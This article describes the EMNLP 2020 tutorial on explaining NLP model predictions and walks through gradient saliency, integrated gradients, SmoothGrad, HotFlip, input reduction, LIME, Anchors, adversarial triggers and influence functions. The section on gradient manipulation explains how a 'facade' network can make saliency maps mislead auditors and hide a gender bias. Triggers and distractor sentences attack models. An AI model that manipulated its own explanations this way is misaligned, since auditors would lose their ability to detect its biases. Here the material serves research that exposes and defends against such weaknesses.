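# "Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models": the EMNLP 2020 tutorial by Eric Wallace, Matt Gardner and Sameer Singh

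## The tutorial, its materials and the questions it asked

"Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models" was a tutorial on methods for explaining why a natural language processing (NLP) model gave a particular output for a particular input. Eric Wallace, Matt Gardner and Sameer Singh taught it over Zoom on 19 November 2020 at EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), a major conference on computer systems that handle human language. The subject is part of interpretability, the wider study of how trained models arrive at their outputs.

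All three presenters had built tools of this kind, according to the biographies and reference list in their proceedings paper, *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models*. Wallace, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, led the development of AllenNLP Interpret, a toolkit for generating explanations. Gardner, a senior research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, was the lead designer of AllenNLP, the software library on which that toolkit was built. Singh, an assistant professor at the University of California, Irvine, had co-written the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. At least five of the methods and tools on the syllabus came from papers that one or more of the presenters had co-written, so they knew the details first-hand but were hardly neutral judges of how well the methods work.

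Four conferences ran a joint call for tutorials that year and received 43 proposals, of which EMNLP took seven, according to the front matter of the Association for Computational Linguistics' *The 2020 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing Tutorial Abstracts* (2020). The other conferences chose from the same 43. Each proposal got three reviews, on criteria including novelty, the instructors' experience and open access to the teaching materials. The organisers classed this one as "cutting-edge" rather than introductory. The programme gave it a single slot of four and a half hours, while each of the other six tutorials had two one-hour sessions.

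The four-page tutorial paper outlines three hours of content. In the tutorial's online repository, Wallace, Gardner and Singh (2020) link to the slides and a video and invite anyone to reuse the slides. Joachim Wagner summarized what the presenters said in the video, which lasts 4 hours 27 minutes. Marasović's University of Washington lecture, *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, includes some of the slides in slightly modified form.

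### Tokens, embeddings, loss and gradients

The presenters expected their audience to know how neural networks represent words and how training adjusts a network. One example covers most of this background for readers who have never trained a model.

A sentiment classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. Given a sentence from Wagner's summary, "The movie was mediocre, maybe even bad.", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Because the model computes only with numbers, it replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred). Layers of arithmetic then turn these lists into two scores, one for "positive" and one for "negative". Finally, the softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities that add up to 1. For this sentence, the model might give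 "negative" a probability of 0.9.

The loss measures how far that output is from a given label. Classification usually uses cross-entropy, which *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) defines as −Σ *y*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ, where *p*ⱼ is the probability of label *j*, and *y*ⱼ is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other. Only the given label's term remains, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that label. With the label "negative", the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. It would be 0.51 at a probability of 0.6 and 2.3 at 0.1.

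A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when one of the numbers it depends on changes slightly. If adding 0.01 to one number in the embedding of "bad" raises the loss from 0.105 to 0.108, the gradient for that number is about 0.3. During training, a program computes gradients for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient-based explanation keeps the parameters fixed and computes gradients for the input embeddings instead. If small changes to "bad" move the loss a lot and small changes to "movie" barely move it, that is some evidence that "bad" mattered more.

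The loss is used instead of the label itself because it reflects small shifts. As Wagner notes, a tiny change to the input almost never flips "negative" to "positive", so the label wouldn't change. When no correct label is available, the slides in Marasović's lecture give the option of using the model's own top prediction as the label.

### Why the presenters wanted explanations

By 2020, neural models were scoring well on many NLP tasks. Wallace and colleagues argued that these models "often solve tasks using simple surface-level patterns", fail unexpectedly and reinforce racial bias, and that these problems are worse when nobody can tell why a model made a prediction. Their argument depends on the findings of the handful of studies they cited.

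One concerns natural language inference, a task in which a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must determine whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should reveal little about the label without the premise. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, where always guessing the most common label scores 34.3%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. Asked to contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she is *not* taking money for them, and many others also used negation. The word "sleeping" was another sign of contradiction, since it rules out nearly any activity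 in a photograph.

Models that saw both sentences relied on the same clues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. The lower score is still far above chance, so the model had learned something besides these clues, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers trained only on hypotheses do well on datasets written by language models, not just on those written by crowd workers. Dataset builders can check for this flaw by giving models only the hypothesis. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two large models tested this way scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

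All three presenters co-wrote one of the cited studies, *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min et al., 2019), on reading comprehension, a task in which a model answers questions about a text. The team used HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that should require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They built a model that scored each paragraph separately and so could not combine facts across them. It reached 67.08 F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer, out of 100), against 69.76 for the best system in their comparison. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs supplied is about an animal, so a model can answer without finding out which animal the reserve protects. Of 100 questions of the type that links two paragraphs through a shared entity, the team judged that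 27 needed both paragraphs. The fault lay at least as much in the dataset as in the model, since people could take the shortcut too. Graduate students who saw only one of the two necessary paragraphs scored 82.06 F1, against 87.37 when they saw all the paragraphs.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models by adding a sentence to the end of a paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One paragraph named John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. After they added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model that had answered correctly changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Average F1 across sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the attack used whichever distractor lowered each model's score most. Human scores fell by only 3.4 points with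 a single distractor chosen at random.

The evidence on racial bias came from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for offensiveness. One classifier flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% for white-aligned English. Its accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), so anyone comparing accuracy alone would have concluded that it served those writers better. The labels were part of the problem, since crowd workers rated African American English tweets as less offensive when told the tweets' likely dialect. Dialect was estimated from word choice, but tweets by people who had reported their own race showed a similar, smaller gap.

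Dialect bias has persisted in newer systems. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open-weight language models sentences with the same meaning in different varieties of English and compared the models' probabilities for adjectives describing a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten models associated African American English with more negative adjectives than standard American English. The study did not test decisions by any housing service. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research that locates the bias at several stages of development, including the filters that select training text and the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training.

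These studies are strong evidence that a high test score doesn't show that a model makes its predictions for good reasons. They offer less support for the tutorial's remedy of explaining individual predictions, because Gururangan, Min, Sap and their colleagues found the flaws mainly by comparing scores over whole datasets. Of the methods used in these studies, only Jia and Liang's distractor sentences appear on the tutorial's syllabus as a way of explaining a prediction. It is a separate empirical question whether a developer who was not already suspicious would have spotted the same flaws from explanations.

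### Four ways to study a model

Wallace and colleagues divided the field into four approaches. In dataset analysis, a researcher looks for patterns in the errors of a model, such as the film-review classifier, or writes a diagnostic test set, such as a set of reviews full of negation. In probing, the researcher trains a small classifier on the model's internal representations to find out what information they contain, such as whether a word is a noun. In the rationale approach, the model itself generates a text to justify its answer. In example-specific interpretation, the tutorial's focus, the researcher takes one review and a trained model's prediction for it, and tries to find out what produced that prediction.

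The presenters passed quickly over the first three. For probing and diagnostic test sets, they referred their audience to *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*, a tutorial given at ACL earlier in 2020. Wagner records the worry that when a model produces a label and a rationale together, the rationale may not describe how the model got the label. The rationale may still be useful as a set of claims for a person to check.

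Within example-specific interpretation, three questions organised the teaching:

1. Which parts of the input led to the prediction? For the review above, the answer might be a score for each word, or a list of the words whose removal changes the label.
2. Which general rules led to it? A rule might be that reviews containing "bad" nearly always come out negative, whatever else they contain.
3. Which training examples led to it? Here the answer is a list of reviews from the training data without which the model would have been less sure of "negative".

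Answering these questions requires different kinds of access. Someone who can only submit text and read the output can still answer the question about input parts, by deleting words and seeing how the output changes. Tracing a prediction to training examples requires the training data, which outsiders often do not have. The question about rules fits a little awkwardly under single predictions, since a rule covers many inputs, but it is closest to the trouble with SNLI. A developer would want to find rules like "If the hypothesis contains *nobody*, answer *contradiction*."

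### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model actually did, and plausible to the degree that it looks reasonable to a person. It can easily be one without the other. If an explanation of the film review highlights "mediocre" and "bad", most people would accept it because they would have picked those words themselves, even if the model had in fact relied on the length of the sentence. A faithful but implausible explanation is the valuable one for debugging. For example, an inference model might answer "contradiction" because of the word "not". An explanation that highlights "not" and ignores the premise would look wrong to a reader, but it would correctly identify what the model relied on.

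The presenters gave mixed assessments of how faithful their own methods were. In the outline, Wallace and colleagues justify their focus on gradient-based methods partly because these are "(largely) faithful" to a model's behaviour. On the next page, under open problems, they warn that interpretations may be unfaithful and that people can manipulate them. Wagner, summarizing the video, writes more bluntly that most of the methods do not accurately reflect the reasons for a prediction. One example from the talk shows how this can happen even with gradients. A developer can design a model so that the gradient for an input feature is close to zero while the prediction still depends mostly on that feature. A map built from gradients will then leave that feature out.

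## Saliency maps, word changes and the AllenNLP Interpret toolkit

The presenters had already released a toolkit, *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), with five methods for finding which parts of an input led to a prediction. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad each produce a saliency map, which scores every input token by its importance to the prediction. HotFlip swaps words until the prediction changes, and input reduction removes as many words as it can without changing the prediction. All five need the gradient of the loss with respect to the token embeddings, so the core of the toolkit is a routine that gets this gradient from any AllenNLP model.

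### How the toolkit gets a gradient

One example in the toolkit paper uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. For the blank in "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient", BERT's top prediction was "nurse" at 47.1%, followed by "woman" at 16.4% and "doctor" at 10.0%.

The toolkit first takes the model's own prediction, "nurse", as the label, even if it is wrong, because the aim is to explain what the model did. It then computes the loss for that label, here −log 0.471, or about 0.75. Finally it computes gradients backwards through the network, and a hook on the embedding layer collects them. A hook is a small function that PyTorch, the library underneath AllenNLP, runs whenever numbers pass through a chosen layer. AllenNLP models turn tokens into embeddings in different ways, but all through one shared interface, so the same hook works for each of them.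 The only model-specific code is the function that turns a prediction into a label, which takes three lines for a classifier.

The map highlighted "her" and "emergency", and Wallace and colleagues concluded that BERT was using the gendered pronoun as well as the hospital setting. Their conclusion is plausible, but the map only measures how the loss changes when the embedding of "her" changes slightly. Replacing "her" with "his" and checking whether "nurse" becomes less likely would be a more direct test and would not require gradients.

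### One score per token

A saliency map needs a single score for each token, but the gradient for a token is a vector with as many numbers as the token's embedding. The toolkit takes the L2 norm, which is the length of that vector. If embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient for "bad" were (0.3, −0.4), the norm would be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Because the norm is never negative, it measures how sensitive the loss is to the word's embedding but not whether the word counted for or against the label.

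The main alternative is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, here 2 × 0.3 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.2. In lecture slides, Lee (2022) explains that multiplying the gradient by the input approximates the effect of setting the input to zero. Zeroing out "bad" would therefore lower the loss by about 0.2, so the word counted slightly against the predicted label. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used the dot product as a fast substitute for deleting each word in turn and rerunning the model. They report that both methods selected the same words for removal.

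The two scores can rank words quite differently. A token whose gradient is large but at right angles to its embedding has a high norm but a dot product of zero. The tutorial slides in Marasović's lecture list the norm, the dot product and a plain sum as options, each with a question mark. They also mention a weakness of all three, which is that a small change to a token's embedding may not mean anything because the result is usually not the embedding of any word.

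### Integrated gradients

Plain gradients also fail when a model's output has levelled off. For example, the function *f*(*a*, *b*) = min(1, *a* + *b*) equals 1 at the point (1, 1), and changing either input slightly leaves it at 1, so both gradients are zero. A saliency map would assign no importance to either input, although the output would be 0 if both were 0. Similarly, when a film review contains several damning words, the model's score for "negative" can be so close to its maximum that no single word seems to matter.

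Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input. For a model *F*, input *x* and baseline *x*′, the score of the *i*-th input number is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the path consists of the points (α, α), where *a* + *b* = 2α. Until α reaches 0.5 the output is still rising and the gradient for each input is 1. After that it is 0. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance travelled (1 − 0) gives each input a score of 0.5.

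These scores add up to 1, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that it holds for nearly any network. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points on the path, and a Stanford University course handout gives the steps. Sundararajan and colleagues say each explanation takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

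For text, the usual baseline is a sequence of all-zero embeddings. No sentence produces such a sequence, so the baseline is more a convention than a natural zero point. The toolkit also loses completeness at the last step, because it takes the L2 norm of each token's scores, and these norms do not add up to the change in output. The axioms do not settle every case either. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to *x*₁, while another method, from economics, splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

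In a real network, the output usually still changes slightly along the flat part of the path. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that in image classifiers, this part contributes disproportionately to the final scores. Integrated gradients therefore reduce the problem of levelling off but don't remove it.

### SmoothGrad

A different problem is that gradients can jump around between inputs that look identical to a person. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image by an imperceptible amount and found that the gradient for a single pixel changed significantly along the way, though the classifier's answer stayed correct throughout. Their remedy is to make *n* copies of the input, add random noise to each, and average the maps:

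SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*x* + εₖ)

Here *M* is the ordinary gradient map and each εₖ is a separate sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The toolkit adapts this to text by adding a little noise to every embedding.

The evidence that SmoothGrad explains what a model did is weak. Smilkov and colleagues tested it only on images and judged the maps by eye, because they had no correct maps to compare with. Less speckle makes a map more plausible but not necessarily more faithful, and they acknowledge that the speckle might reflect how the network works. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that SmoothGrad adds noise of its own, because some of the noisy copies fall outside the range of valid inputs.

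Wagner writes in notes on the video that plain gradient maps do not work well in practice, and lists averaging the gradients over nearby points and averaging them along a path as fixes.

### Swapping words with HotFlip

A saliency map doesn't show what would have happened if an important word had been different. HotFlip (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) finds a replacement word that changes the prediction. Trying every possible swap would be slow, because a ten-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words would require running the model about 300,000 times. HotFlip instead estimates the effect of every swap from one run of the model and one gradient computation.

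The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way from the old word to the new one. If **e**ₐ and **e**ᵦ are the embeddings of the old and new words, and **g** is the gradient at that position, then

change in loss ≈ (**e**ᵦ − **e**ₐ) · **g**

*OutFlip* (2021) writes the same estimate using a vector with −1 in the old word's place in the vocabulary and 1 in the new word's. Suppose a model labels a review "positive" with a loss of 0.1, a probability of about 0.90. If the embeddings of the old and new words are (1, 1) and (3, 0), and the gradient is (0.3, −0.4), the estimated change in loss is 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.4) = 1.0. That would raise the loss to 1.1 and lower the probability of "positive" to about 0.33, so the label should flip to "negative". The estimate holds only for small changes to the embedding, and swapping a word makes a large one, so the program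 has to run the model on the new sentence to check.

In the toolkit paper's example, a sentiment model labelled this review positive: "an interesting story about two lovers, I would recommend it to anyone!" When HotFlip replaced "anyone" with "inadequate", the label became negative. This result is hard to interpret because the new sentence is ungrammatical and "inadequate" is a negative word. It may show more about how the model treats "inadequate" than about why it labelled the original review positive.

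Ebrahimi and colleagues designed the method mainly for models that read text letter by letter. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news story about Soweto changed such a model's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech", though people could still read the story. Replacing whole words is harder. When the team required replacements to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and left stop words (common words such as "the") unchanged, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. The swap from "anyone" to "inadequate" would have broken the part-of-speech rule.

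According to Wagner, the presenters were frank about this weakness. In a review that described stunts as "tony hawk-style", a search for adversarial examples replaced "tony" with "cookie-cutter", an unhelpful change. A more useful example was a fill-in-the-blank test for a pronoun, where replacing "doctor" with "woman" changed the model's answer. Even so, Wagner sums up such explanations as "rarely actionable".

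### Removing words

Input reduction removes the least important word, checks that the prediction hasn't changed, and repeats until removing another word would change it. The remaining words should be the ones the model needed. The result is sometimes sensible. In the toolkit paper, a model that marks names in text needed only "in downtown" to label a name as a location.

The shortened text is often nonsense. Feng and colleagues tried the method on answering questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), answering questions about an image (VQA), and inference (SNLI). They shortened only the question or the hypothesis, not the paragraph, image or premise. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

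The team then gave crowd workers 200 examples per task, all of which the model had answered correctly in both full and reduced form. The scores below are F1 for SQuAD and percentages correct for the other tasks.

| Task | Average words left | People, full input | People, reduced input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.11 | 40.60 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.40 | 27.66 |
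| SNLI, neutral | | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76.20 | 60.60 |

People did much worse on the reduced inputs except where the answer was "neutral", perhaps because people naturally guess "neutral" when a hypothesis has lost most of its content. When asked to choose between a reduced input and one with words removed at random, they picked each about half the time.

Feng and colleagues attribute this more to the models than to the method. The models had never been trained to be uncertain about broken inputs, so their confidence stayed high after the sentence stopped making sense. For "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the program removed "Broncos" first because the gradient ranked it as the least important word. The paragraph named practice grounds for two teams, so nobody could answer the shortened question, yet the model's confidence hardly changed.

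After the team trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, reduced SQuAD questions averaged 4.97 words instead of 2.27, and people's score on them rose from 31.72 to 51.61. The models' accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall. Input reduction therefore looks more useful for testing overconfidence than for finding the words behind a prediction.

### Adding a distractor

Jia and Liang used distractor sentences, which are not among the toolkit's five methods, to find differences that a model misses but should recognize, such as the difference between a sentence that answers a question and one that only shares its words. HotFlip instead searches for changes that affect a model's prediction when they should not.

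They built each distractor in four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program changed key words, turning "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign". It then picked a fake answer of the right type, "Central Park", and combined it with the changed question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers fixed the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

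These sentences more than halved the average score of the sixteen models. On four of the models, Jia and Liang also tried adding ten words in any order, which they chose by repeatedly querying the model, and average F1 dropped to 6.7. A successful distractor is at least an easy-to-understand explanation of a single prediction. If a model switches to an answer from a sentence about the wrong division of the wrong company, it was probably matching words.

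### The coding session and the toolkit's later history

According to the proceedings paper, the tutorial would include a walkthrough of AllenNLP Interpret. Wagner reports that the presenters instead taught participants to write the methods from scratch, arguing that this is easy, gives people more flexibility and saves them from learning someone else's interface. For gradient methods, participants needed one function to label an example with the model's prediction and another to attach a temporary hook and collect the gradients. If a sentence contained several names, they also had to mask all but the one being explained out of the loss. To make the noisy copies that SmoothGrad averages over, they needed only a second hook that alters the embeddings as they enter the network. For methods that only need a model's inputs and outputs, the presenters covered only the function that generates altered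 examples.

This was good advice, because someone who had learned to write a gradient hook in PyTorch could carry on without the toolkit when development of AllenNLP, the library underneath it, stopped. Wallace and colleagues had won the Best Demo paper award at EMNLP in 2019, but the AllenNLP team later put the library into maintenance mode. They would add no features, update no dependencies, and fix bugs only until 16 December 2022. They asked for a volunteer to maintain the Interpret component, adding that "there is no alternative to it".

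### Are gradients faithful?

The presenters called gradients "(largely) faithful". The main alternative at the time was attention, a mechanism many language models use to set how much each token contributes to the next stage of computation. Because these contributions are already numbers, people often displayed them as heat maps and read them as explanations.

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace (not the tutorial's Eric Wallace) objected in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights often disagreed with gradient scores, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, not just its attention weights. The tutorial took a milder position. In Wagner's account, attention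 maps and gradient maps are answers to different questions, and gradients have the practical advantage of working on models without attention.

Jain and Wallace's comparison uses gradients as the standard for judging attention. A month before the tutorial, *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020), co-authored by Eric Wallace and Singh, undermined that standard. The paper gives good reasons to trust gradients: they depend on all of a model's parameters, describe a linear model exactly and closely approximate other models near a given input. It then shows how a developer could exploit this local approximation.

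The developer trains a small second network, the "facade", to have very large gradients on chosen words while giving every label about the same score. Adding its outputs to the real model's barely affects the predictions, but its gradients dominate those of the combined model. This is possible because a function can have small values and still have a steep slope. For example, 0.01 × sin(100*x*) never adds more than 0.01 to an output, yet its slope reaches 1. The developer can also interweave the two networks' parameters so that the result looks like one larger model.

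On sentiment analysis, the combined model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues built one facade to draw attention to the first word of each sentence. The first word got the highest plain-gradient score in 8.3% of sentences before the change and in 99.5% after it. With SmoothGrad, the share rose from 7.9% to 98.3%, but with integrated gradients it rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%. A facade aimed at stop words also distorted input reduction, raising the share of stop words in the reduced sentences from 21.7% to 61.5%.

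The team also tried to hide a real bias. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data with few female surgeons or male physicians. Plain gradients gave gendered pronouns 15.2% more weight than the average token. After the team added the facade, these pronouns got 55.9% less weight than average, so an auditor relying on these maps would have less reason to suspect the model. Integrated gradients still showed the bias.

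Wang and colleagues attribute this resilience to integrated gradients depending only on a model's outputs, not on how it was built. But plain gradients also have that property, so completeness is probably the better explanation. The scores must add up to the change in output, and the facade hardly changes the output. The protection is only partial, because when the team also trained the original sentiment model to have weak gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentences.

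A facade has to be added deliberately, so these results don't imply that ordinary models have gradients this misleading. But because a developer could add one, gradients cannot settle a dispute between a developer and an auditor. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible. LIME, for instance, doesn't use gradients, although other researchers have found ways to fool it too.

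It is fair to call gradients "(largely) faithful" as a measure of how a model reacts to tiny changes. The description is too generous for gradients as an explanation of why the model made its prediction, because a word can matter a great deal even when tiny changes to it do nothing. Researchers still use gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component inside a language model, and these estimates are still unreliable where a softmax has levelled off. In a lecture on these methods, Sarti (2026) called saliency "a bit of a fuzzy concept" and said that researchers deliberately leave its definition vague because it is very hard to formalise what makes part of an input important to a prediction.

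## Local models, general rules and training examples

A developer can look for important words without gradients by using leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time, reruns the model and records how much the score changes. *Interpreting NLP Models* (2025), a university lecture, gives an example where this works well. A sentiment model gave "that movie was not great, in fact it was terrible!" a 0.97 probability of being negative. The probability fell to 0.80 without "not" and rose to 0.99 without "great". So "not" counted towards the negative label and "great" against it, a distinction that the toolkit's gradient norms cannot show.

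Leave-one-out fails when two words carry the same signal, as "mediocre" and "bad" do in the film review from Wagner's summary. Suppose a model scores the review at 0.95 negative with both words, 0.90 with only one of them and 0.10 with neither. Deleting either word alone lowers the score by only 0.05, so both look unimportant, although deleting both would lower it by 0.85.

Trying every combination of deletions would reveal this, but a 20-word review has more than a million combinations. Trying only some of them and fitting a linear model takes less computation. The linear model gives each word a fixed number of points and adds up the points of the words present. When fitted with equal weight on all four versions of the review, it gives each word 0.425, the average of the 0.80 a word adds when the other is missing and the 0.05 it adds when the other is present.

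### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) turns this idea into a general method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe four steps:

1. Sample. The program makes many copies of the text (5,000 in one of their examples), deletes a random selection of words from each, and notes which words remain.
2. Query. It runs the model on every copy and records the score.
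3. Weight. It gives each copy *z* a weight of exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original text *x*, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit. It selects a limited number of words and finds the points for each that bring the linear model closest to the real one, counting errors on heavily weighted copies more. These points are the explanation.

The third step strongly affects the answer. If the full review has a weight of 1, the versions missing one word 0.5 each and the version missing both 0.1, the points for each word drop from 0.425 to 0.20. With even more weight near the original, the points approach 0.05, the misleading leave-one-out answer. There is no correct value of σ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns more generally that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

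A linear model also cannot represent two words that duplicate each other. The equal-weight fit predicts a score of 1.14 for the full review, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the samples and showing users the result.

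Durrett points out in the 2024 lecture *Interpretability* that deleting words also produces unnatural texts, on which the model may behave oddly. Input reduction has the same problem. LIME can also be slow because it runs the model many times. On a laptop, explaining one prediction made by a collection of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds, but explaining one made by an image network took about ten minutes.

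Still, LIME has exposed at least one serious flaw that a test score did not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This is only one example, but it is better support for explaining individual predictions than the dataset-wide studies the tutorial cited.

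### Anchors

A LIME explanation applies to one sentence, and it is unclear how far it carries over to others. For example, "not" counts towards a positive label in "not bad" and towards a negative one in "not good". *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes coverage, which is how often people think they can predict the model's behaviour from an explanation, from precision, which is how accurate those predictions are.

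Their later method, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) presented in *Anchors*, gives up some coverage for high precision. An anchor is a rule of the form "if these words are present, the model predicts this label". To test a candidate rule *A* for an input *x*, the program keeps the words in *A*, varies the rest, and estimates

precision(*A*) = P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* contains *A*)

where *f* is the model's label and *z* is a varied copy of the input. If the precision is below a chosen threshold, the program extends the rule and tests again.

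*Anchors*, a set of student slides by Koszut from the University of Cambridge, uses the sentence "This movie is not bad". Suppose a model labels it positive and the precision threshold is 0.95. A rule that keeps only "not" allows variants such as "This movie is not good", so its precision might be 0.60. A rule that keeps "not bad" allows "This audio is not bad" and "This novel is not bad". Its precision might be 0.97, which is above the threshold, so the program stops there.

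Estimating precision takes a lot of sampling. The Alan Turing Institute notes that the search may find no suitable rule if the threshold is too strict. A rule can also be too long to be useful. One that lists every word of the sentence has perfect precision but covers no other sentence.

In their outline, Wallace and colleagues put Anchors under "global decision rules", while Ribeiro and colleagues call anchors "local" conditions. "Local" is more accurate, because Anchors measures a rule's precision only on variants of one input. A rule that holds for every variant of "This movie is not bad" could still fail on "The acting is not bad, but nothing else works".

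### Triggers and patterns in the data

Universal adversarial triggers are closer to global rules. A trigger is a word or short phrase that pushes a model towards a particular prediction when added to almost any input, whereas HotFlip looks for a change to one input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) added a single word to the start of hypotheses in SNLI, the inference dataset whose wording gives away many of its labels. Accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.94% to 0.55%. With one trigger word, a model labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions.

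A model that uses the premise shouldn't change its answer so consistently because of one word, so the drop is strong evidence that the models had learned to treat certain words as signs of contradiction, whatever the premise. Wallace, Feng and colleagues report that the triggers match known biases in SNLI, such as the clues that Gururangan and colleagues had found. They also tested the words on a third model, which they had not used to find them, and its accuracy on entailment pairs fell the most. This suggests that the rule came mainly from the shared training data and not from a quirk of one network. Wagner says a trigger may be a good feature given the data, even though developers want the model to use other content.

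Not every dataset pattern produces such a trigger. On contradiction pairs, the added words lowered average accuracy by only 8 to 19 points, depending on the model. One likely reason involves lexical overlap, which the tutorial also covers. Models often answer "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and no fixed word can create that overlap with every premise. Finding a rule about the relation between two sentences requires a different kind of explanation.

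### Influence functions

Since a model learns these rules from training data, a developer may want to know which examples it learned them from. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes, but retraining once per example is far too slow. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a method from statistics that estimates the change without retraining.

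Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss *R*(θ) over *n* examples. Now give one example *z* a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ) instead. At the new minimum, θ̂ + Δ, the gradient must be zero:

∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

The gradient of *R* was zero at the old minimum. After a small move Δ it is about *H*Δ, where the Hessian *H* is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. To a first approximation, then, *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) = 0, which gives

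Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* means setting ε = −1/*n*. Multiplying the resulting Δ by the gradient of the loss on a test input gives the estimated change in that loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*z*_test, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

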